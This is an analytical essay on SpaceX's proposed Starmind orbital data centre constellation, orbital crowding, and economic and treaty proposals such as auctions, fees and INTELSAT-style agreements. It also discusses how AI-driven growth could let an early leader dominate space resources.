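SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, leaving room for several systems of the same size. It gave this layout in March, before the FCC settled on six groups of orbits:

| Altitude | Tilt | Rings | Satellites per ring | Gap between satellites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | About 30° | 750 | 333 | 134 km | 249,750 |
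| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 11,131 | 4 km | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | About 30° | 750 | 333 | 138 km | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 22 | 11,539 | 4 km | 253,858 |

The gap between satellites in each ring is the ring's length divided by its number of satellites. In a sun-synchronous ring, a satellite would pass a given point about every half second.

SpaceX calculated its percentage by imagining a tube 1 km wide around each of the 1,544 rings. Each ring is about 45,300 km long, so the tubes contain about 55 million cubic kilometres, out of 1.1 trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but volume is the wrong measure. The 44 sun-synchronous rings hold half the satellites but make up less than 3 percent of the tubes, so the most crowded part of the system barely affects the result. Another operator also cannot avoid a tube by flying beside it, because any two circular orbits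 at the same altitude cross twice.

Suppose SpaceX fills the 22 rings between 707 and 744 km, and a newcomer's satellite crosses them at right angles about 29 times a day. The rings are about 1.8 km apart in altitude, and the satellites in each ring are 4 km apart. Because the newcomer's satellite and the ring satellites are all moving, the 4 km spacing becomes 4 × cos 45°, or 2.8 km, when measured across the newcomer's path relative to them. This gives one Starmind satellite for every 5 square kilometres. A circle of 1 km radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, so the newcomer's satellite comes within 1 km of 0.63 Starmind satellites per crossing on average, or about 18 a day.

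A new constellation of 1,000 satellites would have 18,000 such passes a day. With good tracking, most would not need a manoeuvre, but both operators would have to check every pass and trust each other's data. The new operator could not avoid the passes by timing its satellites' crossings, because satellites in neighbouring rings move about 17 km relative to one another on every orbit, so the gaps never line up for long.

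Passing through the band is easier than staying in it. A rocket crosses the 37 km of altitude in moments, so "wall" was an exaggeration. But many satellites climb slowly on electric thrusters. One that gained 7 km a day would take about five days to cross the band and would pass within 1 km of another satellite about ninety times.

Small debris is a harder problem because nobody can track it well enough to dodge it. If each Starmind satellite presents 500 square metres to an oncoming fragment, a single fragment crossing the full band at right angles would hit a satellite about once a year. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70–75 m, so an area of that order is plausible. Each hit could create more fragments, and some would spread into the orbits that other operators had chosen to stay clear of Starmind.

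About 390 km of altitude between 500 and 1,002 km would remain outside the bands in SpaceX's layout. At SpaceX's spacing, one sun-synchronous ring at each step would fit about 2.5 million more satellites there, which supports the company's claim. But SpaceX can pack its rings tightly because it controls every satellite in them. Google's Project Suncatcher, a research plan for orbital data centres, would pack satellites even more tightly, with 81 flying in formation within a kilometre of a central point.

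Independent operators would want more distance. If they kept their rings 10 km apart and their satellites 40 km apart, the same 390 km would hold only about 43,000 satellites. Room for latecomers therefore depends on a safe distance that no treaty sets, and current estimates differ by a factor of nearly sixty. An international spacing standard would do more to resolve this than a percentage of volume, especially if it required large operators to leave usable gaps between their rings.

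The altitude also determines how long the crowding lasts. Below 600 km, air drag usually brings down a dead satellite within years, so the space clears fairly soon after an operator stops launching. At 700 to 1,000 km, dead satellites can stay up for decades or centuries. The FCC has not yet required reliable disposal at those altitudes for Starmind. Such a requirement would protect later users, whether or not anyone regards it as a rule about priority.

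### The rivals

Marcia Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. By late November, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application and was still reviewing the others.

Starcloud, an American start-up, applied for up to 88,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits. Blue Origin applied for 51,600, between 500 and 1,800 km, the same month it commented on SpaceX's plan. If the FCC approves both applications in full, SpaceX will still hold about 88 percent of the satellites in the three authorizations. Both rivals' altitude ranges include the 707–744 km band, so they have reason to plan around SpaceX's layout before any Starmind satellite has flown.

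The first approval does not legally exclude later applicants. The FCC could give Starcloud and Blue Origin similar terms, and neither would owe Starmind any protection from radio interference. Their practical disadvantage is in launching satellites. Starcloud's first test satellite reached orbit in 2025 on a SpaceX rocket, and the company depends on this competitor for launches unless it can find another cheap supplier. Blue Origin has its own large rocket but has flown it much less often than SpaceX has flown its rockets.

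Chinese companies do not need the FCC's permission unless they want to serve the United States. A group led by the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body computing constellation in May 2025 and plans about 2,800. If China and the United States fill the sunlit rings separately, an FCC rule on spacing will bind only American licence holders and foreign operators that want American customers.

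### A paper claim or a building plan

There are good reasons to treat the million satellites as a paper claim. SpaceX does not have to launch any of them for seven years and loses no deposit if it never does. Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and the short life of computer chips allow a pilot fleet at most. In all four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing costs more in orbit than on Earth, from roughly 1.5 times as much to more than 3 times as much.

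Launches are the tightest limit. SpaceX stated in its share-sale filing that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales counts about 145 launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared for Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, which had reached orbit only twice.

But SpaceX is also spending money on the project. It has ordered 6,000 racks of computers for 2027 and plans a one-gigawatt deployment, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026). If those racks use the whole gigawatt, each draws about 167 kW. At one rack per satellite, SpaceX would need 6,000 satellites, more than half as many as Starlink has today.

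Cooling such a satellite looks difficult but possible. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, and a flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

*P* = 2*εσAT*⁴

where *A* is the panel's area, *T* its temperature in kelvin, *ε* its efficiency as a radiator (about 0.9) and *σ* a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 60 °C this comes to about 1,250 watts per square metre, so 167 kW needs at least 133 square metres, and somewhat more to offset heat from the Sun and the Earth. On a satellite 70 m long, that is a strip about 2 m wide. The panels, pumps and pipes add weight, so cooling raises the cost of launching a satellite more than it limits how many can work.

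The launch figures suggest a fleet larger than a pilot but smaller than a million satellites. If "thousands" means 5,000 to 10,000 launches for 100 gigawatts, 145 launches a year could carry 1.5 to 2.9 gigawatts, or roughly 9,000 to 17,000 satellites of 167 kW each. Reaching 100,000 satellites by November 2035 would require launching about 11,000 a year, starting now. SpaceX could conceivably come close if Starship flew as often as its approvals allow and carried little else. Meeting the next deadline would require launching 133,000 a year, which is out of reach without many more launch sites and much cheaper flights.

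Cost may decide the matter before physical limits do. A company that could not get power on the ground for years would pay one and a half times the ground price for a data centre in orbit, but probably not three times. Both figures will change with the price of launches, which SpaceX largely controls for itself and many of its rivals.

Starmind is probably a real project with an inflated claim, as are many large constellation filings. SpaceX risked little by inflating it, since the milestone formula has no penalty for asking for too much. If SpaceX launches only the 6,000 satellites that its rack order suggests and keeps them running until November 2035, the ITU's formula would let it keep an authorization for 60,000, more than Blue Origin has requested in total.

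## Auctions, fees and tradable rights

A place in the ITU's queue is free apart from filing fees and the cost of coordination, so a company that holds one has little reason to give it up to someone who would make better use of it. Since the late 1970s, economists have proposed charging for orbits and frequencies. Early claimants could then give up positions they no longer need, but the richest companies could also buy every good position.

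### The case for a price

In 1984 the FCC had about seventy pending applications for geostationary positions serving the United States, more than that part of the orbit could hold. In *Slicing the Geostationary Pie*, Macauley and Portney attributed the rush to the fact that positions were free. Applicants lost nothing if they never launched. Macauley and Portney expected a charge to drive out speculative claims and make operators fit more capacity into the best positions, much as developers build skyscrapers where land is expensive.

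In *Allocation of Orbit and Spectrum Resources for Regional Communications*, Macauley (1997) later estimated how much an operator would save at each longitude by using a satellite instead of the cheapest ground network. According to Rao (2016), in *Paper review*, the best positions were worth about ten times as much as the others. These values are upper limits, because an operator that lost one position could usually take the next best. Rao also notes that satellites in the best positions already used each unit of orbit seven to ten times as intensively as satellites elsewhere. Crowding had evidently made operators economize on orbit without a price, so the gain from charging for it may be smaller than the theory implies.

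In *Latecomer Cost Handicap*, written in the mid-1980s, Levin focused on who bore the costs. The first satellites took the C-band, around 4 and 6 GHz, where equipment was cheap and rain caused little interference. As it filled up, latecomers had to move to higher frequencies. Among American satellites of the time, a transponder in the higher Ku-band cost an average of $930,000 a year, compared with $386,000 in the C-band. Another estimate put the extra cost at no more than 30 percent. Whatever the true difference, a latecomer should have been willing to pay almost that much for a place in the C-band, which early users had received for free.

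Latecomers also benefited from the pioneers' research. INTELSAT's investment cost per telephone circuit fell from $32,500 a year for its first satellite in 1965 to $662 for the generation planned for 1986. Levin doubted that such savings cancelled the first users' advantage, since their own running costs had fallen too.

### One position, two bidders

Suppose that only one of two companies can use a position for the next 15 years. Company A filed first and would earn $2 million a year there after its other costs. Company B came later and would earn $5 million a year. Ignoring interest, the position is worth $30 million to A and $75 million to B.

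| Rule | Who uses the position | Who receives money over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, with no transfers | A | Nobody |
| Auction | B | The auctioneer, just over $30 million |
| Annual fee of $3 million | B | The fee collector, $45 million |
| Tradable permit, given free to A | B | A, between $30 million and $75 million |

Suppose two satellite operators, A and B, want the same orbital position, and B would earn more from it. At an auction, A stops bidding at $30 million, so B needs to pay only slightly more. A $3 million annual fee makes the position unprofitable for A but not for B. If A already holds a permit that it can sell, B can offer A more than A would earn by keeping the position.

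A regulator setting an annual fee has to guess what the position is worth. If it charges less than $2 million, A stays, and if it charges more than $5 million, nobody wants the position. But a fee also gives an operator a reason to leave if the position later becomes less profitable. If the fee is $3 million and B's earnings fall to $1 million in year eight, B will leave to avoid paying it. A winning auction bid gives B no such reason, because B could not recover the money by leaving. A tradable permit has a similar effect to a fee, as long as somebody else will buy it.

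Free permits reward whoever filed first. In low orbit, they would turn filings for satellites that exist only on paper into assets, and Rwanda's filing for 337,320 such satellites might become valuable. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, suggests a system that avoids this, in which a regulator would auction tradable shares of the interference that a band can tolerate, with safeguards against speculation and concentration. Operators whose satellites caused less interference would need to buy fewer shares.

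### What governments have sold

By May 2015, Brazil's telecommunications regulator had held six auctions of orbital positions, selling the right to operate satellites under Brazil's ITU filings. The winners still had to coordinate with countries that had filed earlier, so the auctions put a price on Brazil's place in the queue without changing the order of priority among countries.

In August 2011, the American company Hughes and the Brazilian operator Star One beat five rivals at auction in Brazil and paid a total of 254.4 million reals, about $160 million, for four orbital positions, according to Connectivity Business News' *HNS and Star One win Brazilian orbital slot auction* (2011). Hughes paid 145.2 million reals for one of its two positions. It later gave back the other, and Eutelsat won it when Brazil auctioned it again, Connectivity Business News reported.

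The 2014 auction results published by SpaceNews illustrate the economists' argument. The winning bids and their premiums imply that all four rights had the same minimum price, about 12.2 million reals, but the bids ranged from 26.8 million to 65 million reals ($28.6 million). A single fee for all four rights would not have reflected that difference.

A year later the Spanish operator Hispasat (2015) announced that it had bought Ku-band rights at 74° West for 15 years. It paid about $16 million, or just over $1 million a year, compared with the roughly $810,000 that Tonga's tenant Rimsat had agreed to pay for each position. Telesat, which had lost in 2014, bought two licences at 63° West, according to SpaceNews. One was for the Appendix 30B bands, in which every country has a reserved share. Yahsat of the United Arab Emirates, which had also lost in 2014, won a position at 20° West for 44.1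 million reals ($14 million, according to Connectivity Business News). The auctions therefore let in companies that had missed earlier opportunities, though nearly all of them were established foreign operators.

Mexico has also awarded positions by public tender. In 2005 it granted a 20-year concession for satellite television at 77° West to QuetzSat, a company part-owned by SES of Luxembourg.

In a 1996 US auction, the telephone company MCI won satellite-television channels at 110° West with a bid of $682.5 million, about 24 times the highest Brazilian price of 2014. But in 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which bars the FCC from auctioning orbital positions or spectrum for international or global satellite services. The act also directs the president to oppose such auctions at the ITU. Satellite companies had argued that if every country held an auction, the operator of a global system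 would have to win dozens of them, and the last few sellers could demand most of its profit. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's reasons for concluding that the ban did not cover satellite television.

The companies' fear was reasonable. A single international auction would avoid the problem, but the act tells the president to oppose that too.

### An annual fee for every satellite in low orbit

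The best-known fee proposal addresses collisions rather than radio interference. Each new satellite in low orbit raises the collision risk for all the others. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) models an annual charge on every commercial satellite in low orbit, at an internationally agreed rate.

The physical half of their model tracks the numbers of satellites and pieces of debris up to 2,000 km. Launches and collisions add to them, and re-entries remove some each year. In the economic half, companies keep launching as long as they expect another satellite to earn more than it costs. In simplified form, with steady costs and revenues, they stop when

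(*π* − *f*)/*k* − *r* = *p*

where *π* is a satellite's annual earnings, *f* the fee, *k* the cost of building and launching it, *r* the return on other investments and *p* the yearly chance of losing it in a collision. A fee lowers the risk that companies will tolerate by *f*/*k*. For a $10 million satellite, a fee of $14,900 lowers it by about 0.15 percentage points a year.

Under the same equation, cleaning up debris does not solve the problem, because a safer orbit attracts more launches until the risk returns to its earlier level. In the simulations, removing half the debris every year at no cost recovered at most 9.5 percent of the value lost to uncontrolled launching, and sometimes increased the loss.

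The model sets the fee equal to the cost that one more satellite imposes on everyone else, now and later. The fee starts at $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by about 14 percent a year, to $235,000 in 2040. These amounts are 0.7 and 11 percent of the $2.1 million an average satellite earned in 2015. The fee raises the long-run value of the industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. Most of the immediate gain comes from launching fewer satellites while low orbit is too crowded.

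Rao and colleagues make some rough assumptions. In their model, half of all debris re-enters every year, which is much too fast for debris at 700 km or more, and debris never sets off a runaway chain of collisions. Both assumptions probably make the benefits look too small. On the other hand, the model's satellites stay up for an average of 30 years, several times as long as Starlink's. The data also predate the big constellations, and Rao and colleagues warn that the fee is probably too high for small satellites. Their results make a good case for charging a fee but are a poor guide to how large it should be.

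The design's best feature for latecomers is that established operators also pay the annual fee. A one-time charge at launch would deter newcomers and encourage companies already in orbit to stay there. Even so, the annual fee would not drive out a successful constellation. The model's fee path implies roughly $33,000 per satellite in 2026. At that rate, Starlink would owe about $360 million a year for its 11,000 satellites, or 3 percent of the $11.4 billion in revenue that *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports for 2025.

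### What later models change

The 2020 model assumes many independent companies, none large enough to influence the market. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* (Guyot, Rao and Rouillon, 2023) instead simulates two broadband companies that choose their orbits one after the other. The first takes the cheapest altitude, 500 km, and launches 29,750 satellites. The second launches only 1,945 satellites, at 603 km. It wins 17 percent of the customers, and its service is available 69 percent of the time.

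Two constellations designed for the public benefit would have about 44,600 satellites in total, compared with 31,700 for the competing companies, and would raise economic welfare by 12 percent. Market power therefore leads to too few satellites in orbit, although uncontrolled launching leads to too many. If each satellite did more than about $150,000 of environmental damage a year, even the two companies' combined fleet would be too large. In *Orbital congestion and satellite broadband competition*, Doyle (2026) also finds that charges or tradable permits can correct the number of satellites but not the lack of competition. A fee that both companies pay gives the first company no particular reason to leave the better altitude.

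Gopalan and Honnappa argue for limiting launches directly. In their model, satellites become worse at dodging debris as the number of fragments grows, so the same launch rate can lead to either a fairly clean orbit or a badly littered one. In one of their examples, once the launch rate passed a tipping point, operators would have to cut it to 26 percent below that point before the orbit recovered. Near such a point, a limit is safer than a fee because nobody can be sure how companies will respond to a fee. Fragments also build up some time after the launches that cause them, so a regulator that waited for debris to accumulate could act too late.

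A limit on satellites in low orbit raises the question of who gets to launch. If replacements for existing satellites count towards the limit, and governments auction the permits, most of the capacity would come up for sale every five to seven years. If replacements are exempt, the limit will shut latecomers out.

A single fee for all satellites is also crude. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) proposes basing the fee on risk, judged by a satellite's mass, altitude, expected time in orbit, ability to manoeuvre and reliability of disposal. The fee would presumably be much higher for Starmind's satellites at 950 km than for Starlink's lower ones. *OPUS* (2023) combines debris physics with launch economics at different altitudes, so governments can compare such policies before adopting one.

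### Rich bidders and poor countries

An auction measures willingness to pay, which depends on how much money a bidder has. Suppose country C's education ministry joins the bidding against A and B. A satellite would be worth $90 million to the country's schools and clinics, more than to either company. But the ministry can raise only $20 million, so B still wins.

The regulator could give poor countries a bidding credit. For the ministry to beat B's maximum of $75 million, the credit would have to cover 73 percent of its bid. The ministry could then make a large profit by selling the position to B, and companies would look for governments willing to bid on their behalf. A ban on resale would prevent this, but it would also prevent a later sale to a better user.

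Sharing the revenue is simpler. Levin proposed that the ITU auction rights and spend the proceeds on telecommunications in developing countries. If operators paid $1 million a year for each of the 321 commercial geostationary satellites of 2021, close to Hispasat's price at 74° West, the total would be $321 million, or about $8 million for each of the forty poorest countries. A country would need more than twelve years to save up for a $100 million satellite, but each year's $8 million could connect 4,000 schools to the internet at $2,000 a school. The connections would be the better purchase for most of these countries.

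Shortly before the 1985 planning conference, Macauley and Portney suggested that the ITU give every country orbital positions that the country could rent out but never sell. A lease would last about seven years, roughly the life of a satellite at the time, after which the country could use the position itself. This would give latecomers both income and later access to orbit, whereas a cash payment or an idle reservation would not provide both.

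The 1988 allotments are hard to rent out because an operator would pay little for the right to serve only one country, such as Malawi. In 2023 governments gained the power to refuse networks that would seriously degrade their allotments, and that power may be easier to sell. A country with no plans for a satellite could in principle ask to be paid for its consent.

Large companies might also buy up more positions than they need. Macauley and Portney thought that antitrust law could prevent this in the United States, and pointed out that the FCC had tended to give new positions to established companies even when it charged nothing for them. No international authority could break up a monopoly on orbital positions.

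### Who could collect, and who could refuse

The treaty ban on appropriating outer space does not necessarily rule out selling permits to use it, because a permit need not confer ownership. Brazil, for example, sold only the use of its filings for a limited time. Charging for the ITU's protection from interference would not turn that protection into property either, and a fixed end date would make it less like property than it is now. Rao and colleagues instead read the ban as covering nations but not private owners, which would also leave room for tradable permits. That reading is doubtful, because a company's permit comes from a government, and a government cannot grant what it is not allowed to own.

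Finding someone to collect the money is harder. Levin observed that no institution could levy an international charge of this kind. Lyall (2005) wanted the ITU to charge a "resource allocation fee" or auction orbital positions. The ITU's members would have to agree before it could charge what a position is worth.

Rao and colleagues propose that governments all charge their own companies the same rate and keep the revenue. They compare this with an agreement among Pacific island states that lease out tuna-fishing rights at a common minimum price. Those states control fishing in their own waters, so foreign fleets pay them. In low orbit, however, the money would go to the countries that license the satellites, mainly the United States, and Malawi would receive nothing. Governments might also undercut one another to attract constellations. A 2024 OECD review, which *Orbital Debris in Earth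 Orbit* cites, found that taxes and performance bonds could bring long-term gains, but that problems of coordination and competitiveness remained unsolved.

Those who hold rights for free have the most to lose from charges, and they have considerable power to refuse them. ITU members normally decide by consensus, and in the 1990s they could not agree even on returnable deposits. Macauley noted that established users had resisted market reforms. She and Portney had earlier proposed, as a compromise, that operators start paying only when they replaced their satellites. Levin hoped to win over American companies by spending the revenue on their equipment.

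Countries that want to charge constellation operators could use landing rights, the permission to serve customers in their territory, instead of waiting for the ITU to act. Rao and Szumilo mention recent proposals to make market access depend on an operator's compliance with rules, much as ports can turn away unsafe ships. A government could make an annual orbital fee one of its conditions and keep the proceeds. Operators would probably pass part of the fee on to customers in that country through higher prices.

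## AI-driven expansion and claims not yet made

Landing rights give governments leverage because satellite operators want customers on the ground. A solar-powered factory far from Earth might need very few customers there, and no treaty sets out how its owner could claim the place it occupied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could make such places valuable much sooner than governments expect, and that whoever takes them first could turn a temporary lead into lasting superiority.

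### From faster research to unowned sunlight

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

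Factories would then multiply faster too, because AI-controlled robots would replace the human workers whose numbers now limit that growth. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 humanoid robot working around the clock could replace about $250,000 worth of labour a year. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could buy another.

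Growth on this scale needs energy. Humanity uses about 0.01 percent as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's consumption. But the Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would provide more than a billion times the energy humanity uses now. Asteroids, moons and planets could provide the materials.

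Nobody owns these resources, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to land that stronger states once seized. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because Russia had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still draws power from that land. In space, a country or company could come to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer, so there might be no obvious moment to object. An industry already in space would also have an advantage because later arrivals would have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity.

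MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to other stars. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, in which case the first division of the stars might be permanent.

### What a head start is worth

A head start does not always grow. If two economies double at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger, with output

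*E*(*t*) = exp(*tⁿ*), where *n* > 1

A leader that is *c* units of time ahead on this curve is exp[(*t* + *c*)*ⁿ* − *tⁿ*] times as large as its follower. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2.

Even at a steady growth rate, a short lead can be decisive if the doubling time is short. Suppose two rivals start a year apart, each with self-copying industry in space that uses one gigawatt, the size of SpaceX's planned first deployment of orbital computing. Each would need roughly 45 doublings to reach the billionfold level, about 4 × 10²² watts of useful power.

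| Doubling time | Time to reach that level | Size of leader relative to follower | Leader's share of the two rivals' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 113 years | 1.3 times | 57% |
| 6 months | 23 years | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | Under 4 years | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

At the slowest rate, a country that started a year late would still get 43 percent, and governments would have a century to negotiate, but at the fastest rate the country would get almost nothing. The case for urgency therefore depends on a doubling time that nobody can measure yet, because nobody has built a self-copying factory in space.

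Growth may be slow at first. A factory on an asteroid would have to make its own parts or wait for a delivery, whereas one on Earth can buy them from thousands of suppliers. Radiation damages electronics, cooling is difficult, and power collected far from Earth is hard to send home. SpaceX's Starmind project is already short of launches, even though it needs only satellites built on the ground. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that AI would speed up work on all these problems. That is plausible for design, but less so for tests that must run for years in orbit.

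### Whether Earth decides the contest first

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has raised a different objection. He suspects, though he says he is unsure, that Earth has so much room for growth that the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. In that case, rules for space would come too late to matter. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025) examines how one country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without aggression or breaking international norms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. The essay was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

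MacAskill and Moorhouse's own formula gives this objection some support. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 2, the leader's economy grows about 3,000-fold and reaches 99 percent of the two economies' combined output. If energy use grew in proportion, the leader could reach that share on Earth, where sunlight carries about 10,000 times the energy humanity uses.

But most of that sunlight falls on other countries or on the high seas. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface. To grow 3,000-fold on solar power, it would have to build far beyond its borders, where other governments could object or demand payment. In space, no one would own the territory it needed. A country that was behind on Earth might also turn to space to overtake the leader. Davidson's objection is therefore strongest if the technology stays in one country and the rest of the world lets that country use the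 oceans.

The leader might also try to keep others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone could deliberately fill low orbit with enough debris to make launches prohibitively difficult. A companion piece, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, calls this unlikely to trap everyone else on Earth for long, but somewhat more likely to make catching up expensive. Rockets could carry tougher shielding without adding too much weight, and Forethought suggests inspecting payloads more thoroughly before launch. Shooting down rivals' rockets might work better, but it would be an act of war, and much of the leader's supposed advantage was that it would not have to go to war.

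### Delaying large-scale extraction

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists several ways to keep space resources from going permanently to whoever arrives first. He presents them as ideas for further research and expects some of the essay's proposals to prove mistaken.

One option is to delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space. A treaty could do this, or the United States and China could refuse to license such projects, which would cover most of the companies able to attempt them. Current policy instead encourages extraction. A 2015 US law recognizes American citizens' and companies' property rights in space resources, and the United Arab Emirates has a similar law. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that a serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want the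 profits and governments fear that a rival will dominate space.

A single large country that refused to wait could defeat the delay. Forethought is more hopeful about agreements of this kind because countries can watch one another build and respond if someone cheats. This would work if industry in space doubled every two and a half years, but if it doubled every month, a government that took a year to notice cheating would already be too far behind to catch up.

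A delay would also have to cover more than extracting materials, because a ban on extraction would not apply to Starmind, which would take only sunlight. A delay would help latecomers if they caught up in the meantime, but if Davidson is right about growth on Earth, the leader would be further ahead when it ended.

### Approval before a claim

Governments could instead require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses space resources. At a minimum, every country able to launch a large project would have to accept the approving body's authority. Latecomers would want votes too, since they have the most to gain from conditions on early claims.

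Countries would find it difficult to agree on the voting rule. If approval had to be unanimous, the United States and China could veto each other's projects, and both would probably prefer to act alone. A majority vote would give latecomers more influence, but would make the leading countries even less likely to join. The ITU's reliance on consensus has similarly delayed reforms.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 attempted something similar. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to creating an international regime for exploiting them. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

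Countries may find it easier to agree on places that nobody can reach yet. Forethought suggests that new space laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. As 80,000 Hours points out, governments care little about gains in the distant future, so they may give them up readily. They may also change their minds once the gains are close. Even so, the clause would make an early grab clearly illegal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would then be more likely to intervene while they still could.

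### Rules that start at a threshold

A government that doubts AI will transform industry has little reason to accept limits on space mining now, but it might accept limits that apply only if the transformation happens. Forethought suggests rules that take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun, in which AI rapidly improves AI, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent the size of Earth's. Countries could agree to these rules before they knew which of them would be ahead.

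The main spacefaring powers would have to accept both the limits and somebody's measurement of the threshold. Measuring it is difficult because the result depends on which activities count. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. Together these are about 0.3 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, and much of the money pays for services on the ground. Growth in satellite broadband and television could therefore bring the total much closer to the threshold without any asteroid mining. If only industry beyond Earth's orbit counted, the figure today would be close to zero.

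A company could also understate its space economy by using its orbital computers to design its own products, because it would have no sales of computing to report. Physical quantities, such as generating capacity in space or tonnage mined, would be harder to hide and easier to define.

Even an accurate threshold might give too little warning. If Earth's economy did not grow, an off-world economy that began at 1 percent of its size would match it after fewer than seven doublings. That would take almost 17 years if it doubled every two and a half years, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. Because the ITU's radio conferences usually meet about four years apart, members would need to write the limits in full beforehand, not just promise to negotiate them later.

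The Moon Agreement has a trigger of this looser kind. Its members must set up the regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible", but the agreement does not define "feasible". A country with equipment on the Moon could always argue that exploitation was not yet close to feasible, or that the time to set up the regime had passed.

### Commitments that must be renewed

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless governments renew them. He mentions a period of 20 years and cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19. The governments that make a rule can add an expiry clause themselves, and this may make agreement easier because nobody has to accept the terms permanently.

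The effect of a rule's expiry matters more than its date. If a treaty banning large claims expires, the strongest country becomes free to make them, whereas if a company's exclusive right to an asteroid expires, the asteroid becomes available to others. Expiry clauses with the same wording could therefore have opposite effects on latecomers. The ten-year limit on priority in the US satellite rules resembles the asteroid example.

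Renewal can also become a formality, as it is for satellite frequency assignments at the ITU. A mining right that renewed as easily would be permanent in practice. Latecomers would need a rule that ends the holder's exclusivity unless an independent body or the latecomers themselves agree to renew it.

Twenty years is also a long time if industry doubles every six months. Forty doublings would multiply it about a trillionfold, and by then the claimant might be too powerful for anyone to remove. Forethought suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, for example by ending a law after AI systems have done a set amount of computation. A faster transition would then bring an earlier review, though someone would have to measure the computation.

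### INTELSAT's interim agreement

MacAskill cites INTELSAT, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, as a successful example of temporary terms. The 1964 agreement that created it appears in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions to an estimated cost of $200 million. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had set up for the purpose, held 61 percent and managed the system. Britain held 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany held 6.1 percent each.

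Votes matched ownership. Any ITU member could join later, and existing members' shares would shrink as a result, but newcomers together could not receive more than 17 percent. The American share therefore could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent.

On fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the United States still needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Under the original shares, Britain had 8.4 percent, so its support alone would not have been enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then make those decisions without any European partner.

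Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists what the other members received besides votes: satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data from the project. They could also own their ground stations, and their companies received contracts roughly in proportion to their shares, provided their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so these were good terms for countries with few alternatives.

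The 1964 agreement also provided for renegotiation. INTELSAT's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. New terms were meant to be in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in effect until a replacement was ready, so delay favoured the United States.

The talks ended in 1971, and the new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, about three years late. They appear in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

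| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shares fixed at the start, then diluted by newcomers | Shares follow each member's use of the system |
| Largest vote | United States, 61%, and never below 50.6% | No member above 40% on the board |
| Equal votes for states | None | An assembly with one vote per country |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for up to six years, then INTELSAT's own staff |
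| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Members must consult INTELSAT and avoid "significant economic harm" to it |

The United States also lost its veto on the board. A decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted vote or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. Five or more small members from the same region could now share a seat on the board, even if they owned very little.

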